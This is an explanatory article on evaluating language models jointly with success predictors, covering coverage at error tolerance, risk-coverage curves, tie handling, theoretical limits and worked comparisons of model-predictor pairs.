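# Scoring an AI model jointly with its success predictor

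## What is scored: a model and a predictor of its successes

A success predictor is a function that estimates, for each input to an AI model, the probability that the model will get that input right. With these estimates, a user can give the model only the work it is likely to do well and send the rest to a person or another system. This is of little use if the model is seldom right, however good the predictor, or if the predictor is too poor to show which answers to rely on. Joint scoring therefore treats the model and its predictor as a pair, and measures how much work the pair can take on and how many errors come with it.

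### A worked case

Suppose an accounts department receives 1,000 invoices a month and wants a language model to read the total due off each one. Each invoice is an instance, meaning one input on which the model either succeeds or fails. The model succeeds if its figure matches the invoice. It succeeds on 800 of the 1,000, so its accuracy is 80%, which is too low to rely on for paying bills.

Before the model reads a scan, the predictor estimates the probability that the model will succeed on it. The predictor may have learned from past results that the model often fails on faded scans and bills in two currencies. The department then chooses a threshold, say 0.9. Invoices with a predicted probability of at least 0.9 make up the accepted region, which the model reads, and a clerk reads the rest.

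Suppose that 600 of 1,000 invoices clear the threshold and the model reads 588 of them correctly. Coverage, the share of all instances that lie in the accepted region, is 60%. Selective accuracy, the model's accuracy on accepted instances, is 588 out of 600, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the selective risk. The clerk handles the other 400 invoices, including 212 that the model would have read correctly.

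If the department lowers the threshold to 0.7, another 150 invoices qualify, and the model reads 117 of those correctly. Coverage rises to 75% and selective accuracy falls to 705 out of 750, or 94%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the error tolerance, the highest selective risk the department will accept. Only the stricter threshold meets a tolerance of 2%, but both meet a tolerance of 10%, in which case the looser one saves the clerk more work. Coverage at tolerance, the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within the error tolerance, summarizes a pair for a particular user.

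In symbols, take n instances. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model succeeds on instance i and 0 if it fails, let pᵢ be the predicted probability of success, and let t be the threshold. Then:

- coverage = (number of instances with pᵢ ≥ t) / n
- selective accuracy = (number with pᵢ ≥ t and yᵢ = 1) / (number with pᵢ ≥ t)

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the same two ratios for classifiers, with a confidence score in place of pᵢ. Terms vary a lot between authors. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that ranks pairs, calls the predictor an assessor and coverage at tolerance the predictably valid region. More confusingly, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses "predictor" for the model itself and "rejector" for the part that decides which cases the model should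 handle.

The practice is much older than language models. In 1957 Chow introduced the reject option, under which a classifier declines to label a case when its probability of being right is too low. NIST, the US standards institute, compared character-reading systems by their error rate at each rejection rate, discarding characters in the order of each system's own confidence. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted accuracy against rejection rate for medical classifiers and showed that a ranking made without rejection can change once rejection is allowed. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formalized the setup as a pair (f, g), where f classifies and g selects, characterized mainly by its coverage and risk. They considered a user who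 sets an error limit, such as 2%, and wants the largest coverage within it. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor, a separate model that learns from another system's test results, and proposed that every deployed AI system come with one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people choosing between AI systems should weigh how well they can foresee each system's successes, and should even put this ahead of performance.

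### Why neither part can be scored alone

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems, each with an expected success rate of 62.5%, so a table of accuracies would show them as equal. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is and system B's on how thick the fog is, so one measurement is enough to predict either. Predicting the failures of systems C and D takes both measurements, and no simple function of the two predicts the failures of E and F. An owner of system A can therefore keep it off winding roads, while an owner of system E has no such rule to follow.

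It is tempting, then, to score the predictor instead. Two measures are common, and each leaves something out.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a perfect predictor gets 0. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. But what counts as a good score depends on the model's accuracy. A predictor that gives every instance the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy q, gets a Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.16 for the invoice model, 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, and about 0.01 for a model that is right once in a hundred tries. The last score looks excellent, even though the predictor doesn't distinguish between instances at all.

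If a model always fails, a predictor that always outputs zero gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a ranking based on the predictor alone would therefore put that model on top. The same problem limits the advice to put predictability ahead of performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concedes this, and its proposals for choosing a system all either trade predictability off against success or combine the two in one metric.

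AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids part of the difficulty. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because these two reference points don't depend on the model's accuracy, AUROC is the better choice for comparing predictors of different models. It is undefined for the always-failing model, which has no successes to rank. A high AUROC also doesn't mean the user can hand over much work. If a model is right on 5% of instances and its predictor picks out exactly those, the AUROC is 1, but the user can hand over only 5% of the work if no errors are allowed. With the invoice pair, whose predictor is far from perfect, the user can hand over 60% at a risk of 2%.

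AUROC also ignores calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. When a calibrated predictor gives 0.9 to a large batch of instances, about 90% of them succeed. Halving every probability would make the predictions badly wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a predictor that gives 0.8 to each of the 1,000 invoices is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish clean scans from smudged ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and ranking, but mixes them in a single number.

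Coverage and selective accuracy depend mostly on how the predictor ranks instances, because the ranking determines which instances are accepted first as the threshold is lowered. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration methods that change the scores but preserve their order do little to improve selective performance. Calibration still matters to a user who wants to take a stated probability literally.

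Pacchiardi and colleagues open their paper with an example in which scoring a system jointly with its predictor favours the less accurate system. One question-answering system has an accuracy of 0.66, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. A second system has an accuracy of only 0.50, but its predictor has a lower Brier score of 0.029. At error tolerances such as 1%, 5% and 10%, the second pair has the larger coverage. Their other example compares two self-driving cars. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, so a human can take over at dusk. The other does better on average, but it fails at random, so the driver never knows when to take over.

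The two Brier scores limit how often each predictor can be wrong at a threshold of 0.5. Every accepted failure and every rejected success adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, so the share of instances on the wrong side of the threshold is at most four times the Brier score. That is about 12% for the second pair and 53% for the first. The bound is loose, and it does not determine coverage at a strict error tolerance, which also depends on where the remaining mistakes fall in the ranking. The second pair is also not better for every user. A user who accepts 34% errors can give the first system every instance and needs no predictor.

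### What the predictor is allowed to see

So far the predictor has used only the input, but it can use other information. What it uses affects both how well it predicts and the resources it needs to run.

An input-only predictor learns from a record of the model's past successes and failures, and each model usually needs a fresh record. Once trained, the predictor takes little compute and saves a run of the model for every instance it rejects. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works equally well with a model that the user can reach only through a vendor's service. However, Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejector that shares nothing with the model often performs worse, because it has to anticipate the model's mistakes without any information from inside it. People can also predict a model's successes, though not reliably. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Nicholas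 Carlini in which human forecasters did only marginally better than guessing when predicting where GPT-4 would succeed.

Other predictors use the model's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes as it processes an input. This requires access to the network and one pass over the input, but the model doesn't need to write an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of those numbers, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Across three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. They predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence and better than predictors without access to the activations.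 The probes did worse on mathematics, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites this as a reason to probe during the reasoning as well as before it.

A predictor can also judge the answer after the model has produced it. Verifiers and content filters work this way, as does a confidence score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Judging a finished answer is easier than predicting beforehand whether it will be right, but the user pays for a full run on every instance, including those that are then passed to the clerk.

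*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which Lexin Zhou and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to tidy messy data. They predicted each model's successes in two ways, from the model's own confidence and with a small external predictor that used only details of the task and the model. Self-confidence did somewhat better at every size, with Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122 against 0.125 to 0.144, but the external predictor did not require running GPT-3. Rejecting only the instances it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The external predictor may well be the better choice for someone who pays per query.

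The boundaries between these kinds are blurred. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy at predicting correctness from activations at the first output token, but on a multiple-choice question that token may already be the answer. (The figure is also hard to interpret without the model's own accuracy, since calling every answer correct would score 75% on a model that is right 75% of the time.) The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads hidden states 48 tokens into the model's reasoning and reaches an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 answers that a detector had classed as not yet stated. Only 45 of those were wrong, so the result rests on few failures, and 15 had in fact been given early in a format that the detector missed. Such a probe is somewhere between predicting an answer and reading one already given.

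A joint score should therefore come with a statement of what the predictor saw and when. PredictaBoard bars the predictor from seeing the model's outputs but allows it to use the model's activations on the input, partly to avoid wasted runs and partly to keep persuasive wrong answers from swaying the predictor. Other rules are defensible for other uses. In the accounts department, 60% coverage means 600 model runs with an input-only predictor and 1,000 with one that reads answers, so a buyer can't tell from the coverage figure alone how many runs to pay for.

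## Plotting the curve and reading off the usable share

The accounts department tried two thresholds and got two combinations of coverage and selective accuracy. Plotting the combination for every possible threshold gives a curve from which each user can choose the combination that suits their needs. Drawing the curve requires only a list of test results and a few lines of code.

### From test results to a curve

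1. Run the model on n test instances and record whether it succeeds (yᵢ = 1) or fails (yᵢ = 0) on each.
2. Record the probability of success, pᵢ, that the predictor gives to each of those same instances.
3. Sort the instances from the highest pᵢ to the lowest.
4. For every k from 1 to n, count the failures among the first k instances. Call this number F(k).
5. Plot one point for each k, using:

- coverage = k / n
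- selective risk = F(k) / k

These points form the risk-coverage curve. Each step down the list lowers the threshold just far enough to accept one more instance, so coverage rises by 1/n. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that this requires every instance to have a different score.

The test instances should be ones the predictor has not learned from. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), which studies models that answer questions about images, splits its 214,000 examples accordingly. It reserves half for the final scores and uses the rest to train and check the predictors.

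The evaluator also has to decide how to count responses that contain no readable answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) had three such responses among 300 and treated them as rejections. That is reasonable if the confidence score comes with the answer. A predictor that uses only the input can't identify in advance which responses will be unreadable, so when a model is scored with such a predictor, unreadable responses should count as failures.

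Below are ten made-up instances, already sorted. The model succeeds on seven of them, so its accuracy is 70%.

| k | Predicted probability | Outcome | Failures so far | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 75% | 25% |
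| 5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 | 90% | 77.8% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 70% | 30% |

Authors plot these numbers in different ways. The accuracy-rejection curve of Nadeem and colleagues has the rejection rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Since the rejection rate is 1 − coverage and accuracy is 1 − risk, a point (c, r) on the risk-coverage curve becomes (1 − c, 1 − r). The eighth row, for example, moves from (0.8, 0.125) to (0.2, 0.875). This rotates the whole plot by 180 degrees, so both versions contain the same information. El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis, so it helps to check the axes before comparing figures from two papers.

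The only real disagreement is about the point where the pair accepts nothing, where selective accuracy is 0 divided by 0. Nadeem and colleagues set it to 100%, while Rabanser and Papernot set it to 0. Starting the curve at k = 1 is simplest.

### Three readings

A user can fix the threshold, the coverage or the error tolerance, and then read off the rest.

Fixing the threshold at 0.9 gives four accepted instances in the table and a selective accuracy of 75%. This reading suits a system that already has a set threshold or a user who can put a price on errors. If a clerk costs $1 per invoice and a wrong payment costs $20, accepting an invoice saves money whenever its chance of failure is below 5%, which means a threshold of 0.95. The reading is a poor way to compare pairs, because a score of 0.9 may mean quite different things for different predictors.

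A handful of thresholds can also leave out most of the curve. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* lists these results, among others:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 changes almost nothing, while raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 removes 46% of all questions. From these rows alone, a user with a tolerance of 5% could tell only that the usable share is between 17% and 63%. The procedure above avoids this problem by using every distinct predicted probability as a threshold.

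Fixing the coverage suits a user who can handle only a limited number of instances without the model. If the clerk can read only 200 of the 1,000 invoices, the model has to take the other 800, so the user needs to know its accuracy on the best 800. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at fixed coverages of 80% and 90%. If the coverage doesn't give a whole number of instances, *ShiftGuard* (2026) rounds up, so 85% of ten instances would be nine.

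Fixing the error tolerance suits a user who has to meet an error limit. In the notation of the procedure:

coverage at tolerance e = the largest k / n for which F(k) / k ≤ e

If no k qualifies, the answer is 0 and the model is assigned no instances. At a tolerance of 20%, the ten-instance pair has a coverage of 80%, with one failure among eight accepted instances. At 10%, the coverage falls to 30%. Once there is a failure on the list, the pair must accept at least ten instances to bring the risk down to 10%, and the first ten include three failures. A tolerance of 1% allows no failures until the pair has accepted 100 instances. One confident mistake near the top of the list can therefore greatly reduce a pair's coverage.

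Papers use different labels for this reading. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* uses C@20% for coverage at a risk of 20%. PredictaBoard labels the same quantity by the required accuracy, so its "0.8 PVR" is coverage at a tolerance of 20%, not 80%.

Users who set a penalty for rejection, a limit on risk or a minimum coverage can all work from the same curve. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule for each is to rank the inputs by their true chance of failure and accept everything up to a cut-off, and that only the position of the cut-off differs.

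### When the curve goes down again

In the table, selective risk jumps from 0 to 25% at the fourth instance, falls to 12.5% at the eighth and then rises to 30%. At a tolerance of 20%, a program that works down the list and stops at the first breach would stop at the fourth instance and report a coverage of 30%. The correct answer is 80%, because the tolerance applies to the accepted instances as a group, and the first eight meet it even though the first four don't. A safer program starts with every instance accepted and repeatedly drops the least trusted one until the risk is within the tolerance.

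The calculation can also be done as a running balance. Each success adds e to the balance and each failure takes away 1 − e. At a tolerance of 20%, the ten instances give:

0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.2, −1.0

The eighth position is the last where the balance is not negative. The balance is negative exactly when F(k)/k is greater than e, so both methods always agree.

In theory the curve shouldn't have such dips. Nadeem and colleagues cite a 1970 result of Chow's that the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises, but the result assumes exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Some dips are due to chance, especially at the left end of the curve, where the risk is averaged over few instances. The fourth instance moved the risk by 25 percentage points, while the 800th in a long list can move it by no more than about an eighth of a point. A hump that remains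 in a large test is more worrying because it suggests that the predictor overrates some kind of instance, perhaps invoices that look clean but have an unusual layout.

Stopping early makes sense only when setting a threshold for future questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) does this, and it requires every stricter threshold to meet the tolerance as well, which rules out thresholds that pass only through a lucky run in the data. On the ten instances this rule would give 30%, which may be a sensible precaution when choosing a threshold for new data but is wrong as a description of how the pair did on these ten. The plain rule takes the loosest threshold whose measured risk is within the limit, and *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) includes it in its comparison under the name "naive".

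Dips in the curve also affect the fixed-coverage reading. At exactly 50% coverage, or five instances, the risk is 20%. If the user needs at least 50%, which is how Franc and colleagues define the problem, the best choice is to accept eight instances, which raises coverage to 80% and lowers the risk to 12.5%.

### Tied predictions

Predictors often give several instances the same probability, for instance because they round. Sorting then leaves the tied instances in an arbitrary order, usually the order of the file, and the score can depend on it. Suppose a predictor gives all ten instances 0.7. If the file happens to list the seven successes first, the code will report a coverage of 70% at a tolerance of 10%, from a predictor that can't tell one instance from another. Shuffling the file first helps but doesn't cure the problem. On average, a random order of these ten instances begins with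 1.75 successes before the first failure, so the useless predictor would still get an average coverage of 17.5%. (With 1,000 instances the same luck is worth only a few instances.)

For coverage at tolerance, the remedy is to treat tied instances as a block and compute the risk only at the end of each block, because a threshold accepts either all instances with the same predicted probability or none of them. The constant predictor, which assigns 0.7 to every instance, can therefore accept all ten instances at a risk of 30% or accept none. Its coverage at a tolerance of 10% is correctly 0.

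With a fixed coverage, the cut may fall inside a block. *ShiftGuard* then uses the expected risk under a random order within the block, and *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) does much the same by charging each tied instance the block's average error. If s instances come before the block, and the block has m instances of which f are failures, the risk after accepting j of them is:

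(F(s) + j × f / m) / (s + j)

These rules can give different answers for the same pair. Suppose the predictor had given the eighth and ninth instances, a success and a failure, the same probability. At a tolerance of 20%:

- A threshold has to accept both or neither. Accepting both means two failures in nine, or 22.2%, so coverage is 70%.
- With averaging, eight accepted instances contain 1.5 failures on average. The risk is 18.75% and coverage is 80%.
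- The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues accepts borderline cases at random, with a probability chosen to use up the tolerance. Here that probability is two thirds, and the average coverage is 83%.

The first figure is right for a system that will run with an ordinary threshold. The third is right only if the user is willing to decide each borderline invoice by a weighted random draw, which an auditor may object to. Franc and colleagues break ties by position in the data when they plot a measured curve. An evaluator should use the same rule for every pair in the comparison and state it next to the results. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that the method of summing between points can also change a comparison of areas under the curve.

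### Why rescaling leaves the curve alone

Steps 4 and 5 of the procedure use only the order of the instances, so changing the probabilities without changing that order, for example by squaring them all, gives the same curve.

Squaring the probabilities does change which instances a fixed threshold accepts. With the probabilities in the table, a threshold of 0.9 accepts four instances. After squaring, the first four probabilities are about 0.94, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.81, and the same threshold accepts only two (the second is 0.9025 before rounding). A user who chooses the threshold from the test results can adjust it to match, but one who relies on the stated probability, as in the example with the clerk's wages, needs good calibration.

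A tolerance of 20% applies to the average failure chance of the accepted instances, whereas a threshold of 0.8 requires each one to have a failure chance of at most 20%. Turning the tolerance directly into that threshold is therefore a mistake, even with perfect calibration, because very safe instances can offset some riskier ones. In the table, the threshold accepts six instances, while the tolerance allows eight. In the solution of Franc and colleagues, too, the highest failure chance accepted is never below the tolerance and is usually above it.

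A user might instead keep accepting instances as long as their average predicted probability is at least 0.8. This makes better use of the tolerance but relies entirely on calibration. The first nine probabilities in the table average 0.804, so the rule would accept nine instances. Two of them fail, so the actual risk is 22.2%, which is over the limit.

Some recalibration methods don't preserve the ranking of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning because it replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, which creates ties. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* leaves it out of its tests on the grounds that it can't change the ranking. That is true for a predictor with a single output score, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that the ranking can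 change when the confidence score is the probability of the top answer among several candidates. Suppose one question has two candidate answers, and the top one has a probability of 62%. Another question has four candidates, with the top one at 60% and the other three equally likely. Halving the temperature raises the first probability to 73% and the second to 87%, so the two switch places in the ranking. The effect is usually small, but it is safer to plot the curve again after recalibrating.

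### The best and worst possible predictor

A coverage of 30% at a tolerance of 10% is hard to judge without knowing what coverage was possible. Two limits help, and both depend only on the model's accuracy a and the tolerance e.

The upper limit comes from perfect ordering, a predictor that ranks every success above every failure. Among n instances there are a × n successes, and these come first. As Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, explain, the selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches a. After that, every additional instance is a failure. With k instances accepted, k − a × n of them are failures, and the tolerance requires:

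(k − a × n) / k ≤ e

Rearranging gives k × (1 − e) ≤ a × n, and dividing by n × (1 − e) gives k / n ≤ a / (1 − e). Coverage can't exceed 1, so:

coverage at tolerance with perfect ordering = min(1, a / (1 − e))

In a real test the number of accepted instances also has to be whole, so it has to be rounded down.

The lower limit comes from an uninformative predictor, whose ranking has nothing to do with success. Whatever share of instances it accepts is a random sample, so the expected risk equals the model's overall error rate at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, uses this flat line as its random baseline. The line is either within the tolerance everywhere or above it everywhere:

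coverage at tolerance with an uninformative predictor = 1 if 1 − a ≤ e, and otherwise 0

No predictor can do worse than this, because the user can accept every answer if the model's overall error rate is within the tolerance, however the predictor ranks them, and coverage can't fall below 0 otherwise. So the predictor affects coverage at tolerance only when the tolerance is lower than the model's error rate.

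For the ten instances, a is 0.7. At a tolerance of 10%, perfect ordering gives a coverage of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, which rounds down to seven instances, since an eighth would bring the risk to 12.5%. The actual predictor gets three. An uninformative one would get none, because the model's error rate of 30% is above the tolerance. At 20%, perfect ordering gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, or eight instances, and the actual predictor also gets eight. Its mistake at the fourth position doesn't reduce coverage at this tolerance, because even a perfect ordering would have to include one failure among its first eight instances. Only a more accurate model could raise the coverage here.

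With so few instances, luck could plausibly explain the results. A random order of these ten would begin with three successes 29% of the time, so the result at the 10% tolerance is weak evidence that the predictor can tell successes from failures. Reaching eight instances at the 20% tolerance is harder to do by luck, because it requires failures in both of the last two places, which happens in one out of 15 random orders.

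The limits also help interpret results on larger test sets. The invoice model has an accuracy of 80%, so at a tolerance of 2% a perfect predictor would let it read 816 of the 1,000 invoices, compared with the 600 it read at the threshold of 0.9. Geifman and colleagues plot the curve of an image classifier on 10,000 test pictures. The classifier's error rate is about 29% overall and about 6% on the half it is most confident about. Its coverage at a tolerance of 6% is therefore about 50%, while perfect ordering would allow 0.71 / 0.94, or about 76%.

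*Reliable Visual Question Answering* reports the best possible coverage next to the measured coverage, so readers can check the formula. The table gives the results for the paper's most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, which has an accuracy of 70.01% and is paired with a predictor trained to judge its answers.

| Error tolerance | Measured coverage | Best possible coverage | a / (1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
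| 1% | 15.7% | 65.7% | 70.7% |
| 5% | 37.9% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 55.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The formula matches at 10% and 20% but is too high at the stricter tolerances because this benchmark gives partial credit. An answer that only one or two of the human annotators also gave counts as partly right, so some of the 70.01% accuracy comes from answers that also add some error. About 77.7% of the questions earn at least some credit, and accepting all of those gives a risk of 9.86%. The formula is exact from that tolerance upward, but at lower tolerances even a perfect predictor has to leave out some of the partly right answers. If every instance either succeeds or fails, the formula holds at every tolerance, apart from rounding.

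Measured coverage is close to the limit at a tolerance of 20%, but less than a quarter of the limit at 1%. So a model and predictor that look nearly perfect to a lenient user can fall far short for a strict one. Some of that gap may be impossible to close if the model's failures are partly random.

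## Comparing a more accurate model with a more predictable one

If both predictors were perfect, the more accurate of two models would always have at least as much coverage at tolerance as the other. Real predictors fall short of perfect ordering by different amounts, so a user can sometimes give more work to the less accurate model. The example below uses round numbers to show when and why this happens.

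### Four pairs on the same 1,000 instances

Model A succeeds on 800 of 1,000 instances and model B on 700. B has one predictor, R. A can be paired with any of three predictors. One is uninformative and gives every instance a 0.8 probability of success. The other two, P and Q, are better. P, Q and R each divide the instances into two bands and give every instance the model's success rate in its band as its probability of success.

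| Pair | Upper band | Lower band |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (uninformative predictor) | 1,000 instances, 80% succeed (200 failures) | none |
| A + P | 500 instances, 95% succeed (25 failures) | 500 instances, 65% succeed (175 failures) |
| A + Q | 700 instances, 92% succeed (56 failures) | 300 instances, 52% succeed (144 failures) |
| B + R | 600 instances, 98% succeed (12 failures) | 400 instances, 28% succeed (288 failures) |

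Because the predictions within a band are tied, the user can accept nothing, the upper band or everything.

| Pair | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 20% tolerance | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A + P | 80% | 0.734 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A + Q | 80% | 0.7625 | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| B + R | 70% | 0.90 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At a tolerance of 20%, A's own error rate is just within the limit, so the user can give A every instance, whichever predictor it is paired with. B fails on 30% of instances overall, so its user has to leave out the lower band. The pair that includes R ranks last, even though R has by far the best AUROC of the four predictors.

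At a 10% risk tolerance, A alone drops from full coverage to none, because its risk is 20% however many instances the user accepts. Adding P or Q lets the user accept some instances, since the upper band of each meets the limit. Q's upper band is larger, so A + Q has the highest coverage, at 70%. P's upper band contains 25 failures among 500 instances, and the tolerance would allow 50. A + P still can't cover more, because adding the lower band would bring the risk back to 20%.

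At a risk limit of 5%, Q's upper band no longer qualifies because its risk is 8%. Q has no smaller, safer group, so the coverage of A + Q falls from 70% to zero. P's upper band just meets the limit, but a 26th failure would reduce the coverage of A + P to zero as well. B + R still covers 60%, which is now the highest coverage.

B + R has the same coverage in all three columns, and the order changes because the pairs with A fall past it. Between the tolerances in the table, the largest coverage belongs to:

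- all four pairs, at 100%, for tolerances of 30% or more
- the three pairs with A, from 20% up to 30%
- A + Q, from 8% up to 20%
- B + R, from 2% up to 8%
- none of them below 2%, where every coverage is zero

If P were the only informative predictor available for A, B + R would lead all the way from 2% up to 20%.

With two bands, AUROC is (1 + s − f)/2, where s is the share of the model's successes in the upper band and f is the share of its failures there. Of A's two predictors, Q has the higher AUROC because it puts 80.5% of the successes in the upper band, while P puts 59.4% there. But Q also puts 28% of the failures in the upper band, compared with 12.5% for P, and at a tolerance of 5% this difference matters more.

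The sharp jumps come from having only two bands, but the order of the pairs does not. If users could accept part of a band at random, as in the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, coverage at a tolerance of 10% would be about 74% for A + Q, 68% for B + R and 60% for A + P. The order would be the same as before at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

### What a reversal requires

A model covers everything if its overall error rate is within the tolerance, so a less accurate model can have larger coverage only when the tolerance is below the more accurate model's error rate. In the example, no predictor could give B larger coverage than A at a tolerance of 20% or more.

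B's coverage also cannot exceed the perfect-ordering limit, accuracy / (1 − e), which is 77.8% at a tolerance e of 10% and 73.7% at 5%. B's pair can beat A's only if A's pair covers less than that. An evaluator can check this before anyone trains a predictor for B. If A's pair already covers 75% at a tolerance of 5%, training one would be wasted work.

Turned round, the same condition gives the lowest accuracy with which a rival could still win:

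accuracy of B > coverage of A's pair × (1 − e)

Against A + P at a tolerance of 5%, this is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. A model that fails on half of all instances could therefore beat one that succeeds on 80% of them, given a good enough predictor. The condition also applies to the opening example of Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which a system with 50% accuracy comes out ahead of one with 66% at a tolerance of 5%. The more accurate system and its predictor must have covered less than 52.6% of the instances, although perfect ordering would have allowed them to cover 69.5%.

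Whether B's predictor is good enough depends on how well it separates successes from failures. Let a be the model's accuracy, s the share of its successes that the user accepts and f the share of its failures that the user accepts. Out of n instances, the user accepts a × s × n successes and (1 − a) × f × n failures. The risk stays within the tolerance if:

s / f ≥ ((1 − e) / e) × ((1 − a) / a)

The left side depends on the predictor and its threshold. The right side is the ratio the predictor has to reach, and it depends only on the model and the tolerance.

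| Tolerance | Ratio needed with A | Ratio needed with B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 8.14 |

Accepting the upper band gives a ratio of 4.75 for P, 2.875 for Q and 21 for R. These ratios agree with the coverage table. P just reaches the ratio required for A at 5%, Q reaches the ratio required for A at 10% but not at 5%, and R meets every requirement for B. A required ratio of 1 or less means the model needs no predictor, because accepting at random gives a ratio of 1.

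Because B is less accurate than A, it needs a ratio about 1.7 times as high at every tolerance, and its user must accept a larger share of its successes to reach the same coverage. To match A + P at a tolerance of 5%, B's user would have to accept 475 successes and no more than 25 failures. That is 68% of B's successes and 8% of its failures, compared with 59% and 12.5% for A. A two-band predictor that did this would have an AUROC of 0.80, while P's is 0.734.

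So B's lead at 5% is less secure than it looks from the gap in AUROC. To match B + R's 600 instances, A would need a predictor whose upper band contains 570 successes and 30 failures. Such a predictor would have an AUROC of 0.78, barely higher than Q's. Before replacing A with B, the user should find out whether someone can build it. With perfect ordering, A would cover 84.2% at this tolerance, more than B could with any predictor.

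### As models improve

If A's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, A would cover every case at a tolerance of 5%, and no model-predictor pair could cover more. As models become more accurate, there is a narrower range of tolerances in which predictability can decide which pair scores higher. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the limiting case, a system that always produces the best possible outcome. Such a system is perfectly predictable because a predictor could forecast success every time and never be wrong.

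That leaves strict error limits, which users with the most to lose tend to set. Suppose A is 99% accurate, B is 98% accurate and the user tolerates one error in 200. A's error rate is twice the limit, so even A needs a predictor. With perfect ordering, A could cover 99.5% and B 98.5%. These ceilings are so close that almost any weakness in A's predictor gives B a chance to cover more. But B has twice as many failures, so its predictor needs a ratio of 4.1, while A's needs 2.0.

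Error rates may also stay high because the work gets harder. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of factual knowledge and used results from leading models to make sure the questions were difficult enough. At launch, the most accurate models got 39% of the questions right. In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-5.5 led with 57%. Even after that large gain, the leading model gave no right answer to more than four questions in ten, so on work like this a model would need a predictor at any tolerance considered here. People probably also make the work harder outside benchmarks, by giving a better model jobs they would not have given the old one.

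### Putting a price on errors

A tolerance treats errors as free up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it. Many users would rather weigh errors against the work that gets done. Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, propose a simple way to do this. A right answer is worth 1, a rejection is worth 0 and an accepted error costs λ (they write ω). The value of a pair is then:

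value = accepted successes − λ × accepted failures

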